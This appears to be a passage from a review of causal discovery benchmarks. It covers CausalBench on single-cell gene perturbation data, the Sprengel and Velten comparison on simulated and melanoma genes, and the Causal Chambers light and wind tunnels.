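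Chevalley and colleagues concluded that methods that use interventions did not outperform those that ignore them. The methods could not run under the conditions the identification theorems require, so this result doesn't contradict the theorems. GES and GIES were too slow for the full network, so the researchers split the genes into groups of 30 and combined the results. They ran DCDI on groups of 50. When 600 genes are split into groups of 30, about 95 per cent of pairs fall into different groups, so the algorithm never considers them. Any gene outside a group can also be a hidden confounder of the genes within it. Real cells also have feedback loops, and they may be at different stages of the cell cycle when measured.

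The databases gave similar results. On K562, 59 per cent of the pairs GES predicted appeared in at least one database, compared with 52 per cent for GIES and 26 per cent for 1,000 random pairs. But GES found only about 1 per cent of the listed pairs, and GIES about 2 per cent. The databases are also a loose standard. They cover well-studied genes better than others, and the benchmark ignores the direction of effects when it uses them. Many entries record that two proteins bind to each other, which does not mean that one gene regulates the other.

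*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a later contest for methods that make better use of the interventions. Methods from the contest take the top places in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025), even when they learn from only a quarter of the suppressed genes. Among them, Mean Difference and Guanlab did well on both the held-out cells and the databases, while Betterboost and SparseRC did well only on the held-out cells.

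For each suppressed gene, Mean Difference calculates how much the average activity of every other gene changes, and it predicts arrows for the largest changes. This is Tian and Pearl's comparison of marginals, except that it uses the size of the change instead of only whether there was one. It has the same weakness: if A affects C only through B, it will tend to add an arrow from A to C. The score based on held-out cells does not penalise this, because it measures almost the same quantity in other cells with the same gene suppressed. The contest shows that interventions contain useful information, but a method can win without separating direct effects from indirect ones.

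Researchers still use the benchmark. *GPO-VAE* (2025) presents a neural network for predicting how cells respond to perturbations and evaluates it with the benchmark's procedure and scores. It compares the network with the interventional methods from the original benchmark, such as GIES and DCDI, which are much easier to beat than the contest winners.

### The same methods on simulated and real genes

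*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested six methods on a different experiment and also ran five of them on simulated genes, so readers can see where the good results from simulations disappear.

The easiest simulation had ten genes, five arrows, an intervention on every gene and no measurement noise. Sprengel and Velten scored the methods from 0 to 1, giving more weight to avoiding false arrows than to finding every true one. AVICI, a neural network trained in advance on simulated causal systems, scored 0.92, DCDI 0.90, Mean Difference 0.80, GIES 0.76, and GRNBoost2, a newer version of GRNBoost, 0.53. The methods based on causal theory had some advantage, and every method that used interventions beat GRNBoost2, which often reversed the arrows.

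Sprengel and Velten then made the simulation more realistic by adding measurement noise. Sequencing a cell detects only some of its RNA molecules, so many genes appear inactive when they aren't. With this noise, DCDI and AVICI lost much of their accuracy, and GIES became the best method for ten genes. But GIES did badly with 40 genes even without the noise, and Mean Difference was best when there were 40 genes and noise. DCDI did not finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes.

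The real data came from melanoma cells in which experimenters had disabled one gene at a time. On the 40 genes with the most favourable data, Mean Difference again scored highest, followed by a version of AVICI trained on simulated gene activity and then GRNBoost2. The other methods scored close to random. Like CausalBench's scores, these are biased towards Mean Difference because they reward predictions that match observed changes in activity.

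Comparing the methods with each other avoids this bias because it needs no ground truth. Sprengel and Velten measured the overlap between two predicted graphs by dividing the number of arrows they share by the number that appear in either. For the 40 chosen genes, the highest overlap was 0.28, between two versions of DCDI. For all 221 genes, the overlap was at most 0.048. Two graphs with so little in common cannot both be nearly complete and nearly correct, so most of these methods must be missing most of the network, adding many false arrows, or both.

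Methods do better on simulated data partly because researchers tend to generate data that satisfy their own method's assumptions. Methods that assume an acyclic system or Gaussian noise, for example, are usually tested on data with those properties. Some methods may also benefit from the pattern in simulated variances that Reisach and colleagues found. More sophisticated simulators don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang ran four causal discovery algorithms on the output of neural networks that predict how cells respond to perturbations. The predictions exaggerated the effects of the perturbations and made the causal network harder to recover.

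### Machines with a known causal graph

In the biological tests, a poor score could reflect either a bad method or a bad standard. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) reduces this problem with two computer-controlled devices, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel, that are simple enough to explain with physics. The light tunnel has a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and several light sensors. The wind tunnel has two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The computer can set 32 of the light tunnel's 41 variables and 21 of the wind tunnel's 32, and can collect millions of observations a day.

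The researchers derived a causal graph for each device from its design and checked it with randomised experiments. An arrow from X to Y means that setting X changes later measurements of Y. A missing arrow is less certain, because an effect may be too weak to detect. A method that misses an arrow in the graph is therefore wrong, but an extra arrow could occasionally be real. The devices also have some hidden confounding. For example, the weather changes the air pressure at all the barometers at once.

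| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GES | light tunnel, no interventions | found strong linear effects, struggled with nonlinear and weak ones |
| UT-IGSP | light tunnel, interventions with unknown targets | same pattern |
| PCMCI+ | wind tunnel, time series | about as good as random guessing |

GES and UT-IGSP both detected that the colour settings affect the light sensors and the electric current. They had trouble with the polarisers, whose effect follows a squared cosine, and with small additional lights near the sensors, which make a visible difference only when the main light is dim or the polarisers block it. Gamella and colleagues consider these failures consistent with the methods' assumptions. The result for PCMCI+ is more worrying because it missed most of the arrows on the kind of data it was designed for.

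Gamella and colleagues also used the light tunnel to test the idea behind ICP. They predicted the reading of the first light sensor with linear regressions on different sets of variables, then changed the light source, the sensor settings and the angle of a polariser. The regression that used only the three colour settings, which are the sensor's causes, had the most stable error. Regressions with more variables were more accurate on the original data but did worse when an intervention affected the extra variables, directly or indirectly. This confirms that causes gave stable predictions in a real system, but the experiment did not test how well ICP would find those causes if they were unknown.

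Gamella and colleagues also tested whether an algorithm could recover hidden settings from the sensor readings they affect. Linear independent component analysis recovered the three colour settings from six light readings, which are a nearly linear mixture of those settings. Its estimates of the fan power and the hatch position from air pressure were distorted, and it recovered almost nothing recognisable from camera images. They tried only this linear method, so the theorems on nonlinear mixtures and multiple environments have not yet had a comparable test.

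The devices are much simpler than a cell, and Gamella and colleagues warn that success on them may not carry over to larger systems. They suggest using the devices as a sanity check. One of their examples, about finding formulas rather than graphs, shows why simulations can't replace even these simple devices. They ran an algorithm five times to find the law relating the polariser angles to the light that gets through. On simulated data that followed the law, with added Gaussian noise, it returned the correct formula every time. On measurements from the tunnel, the formula depended heavily on the algorithm's random starting point, although all five formulas fitted the data about equally well.
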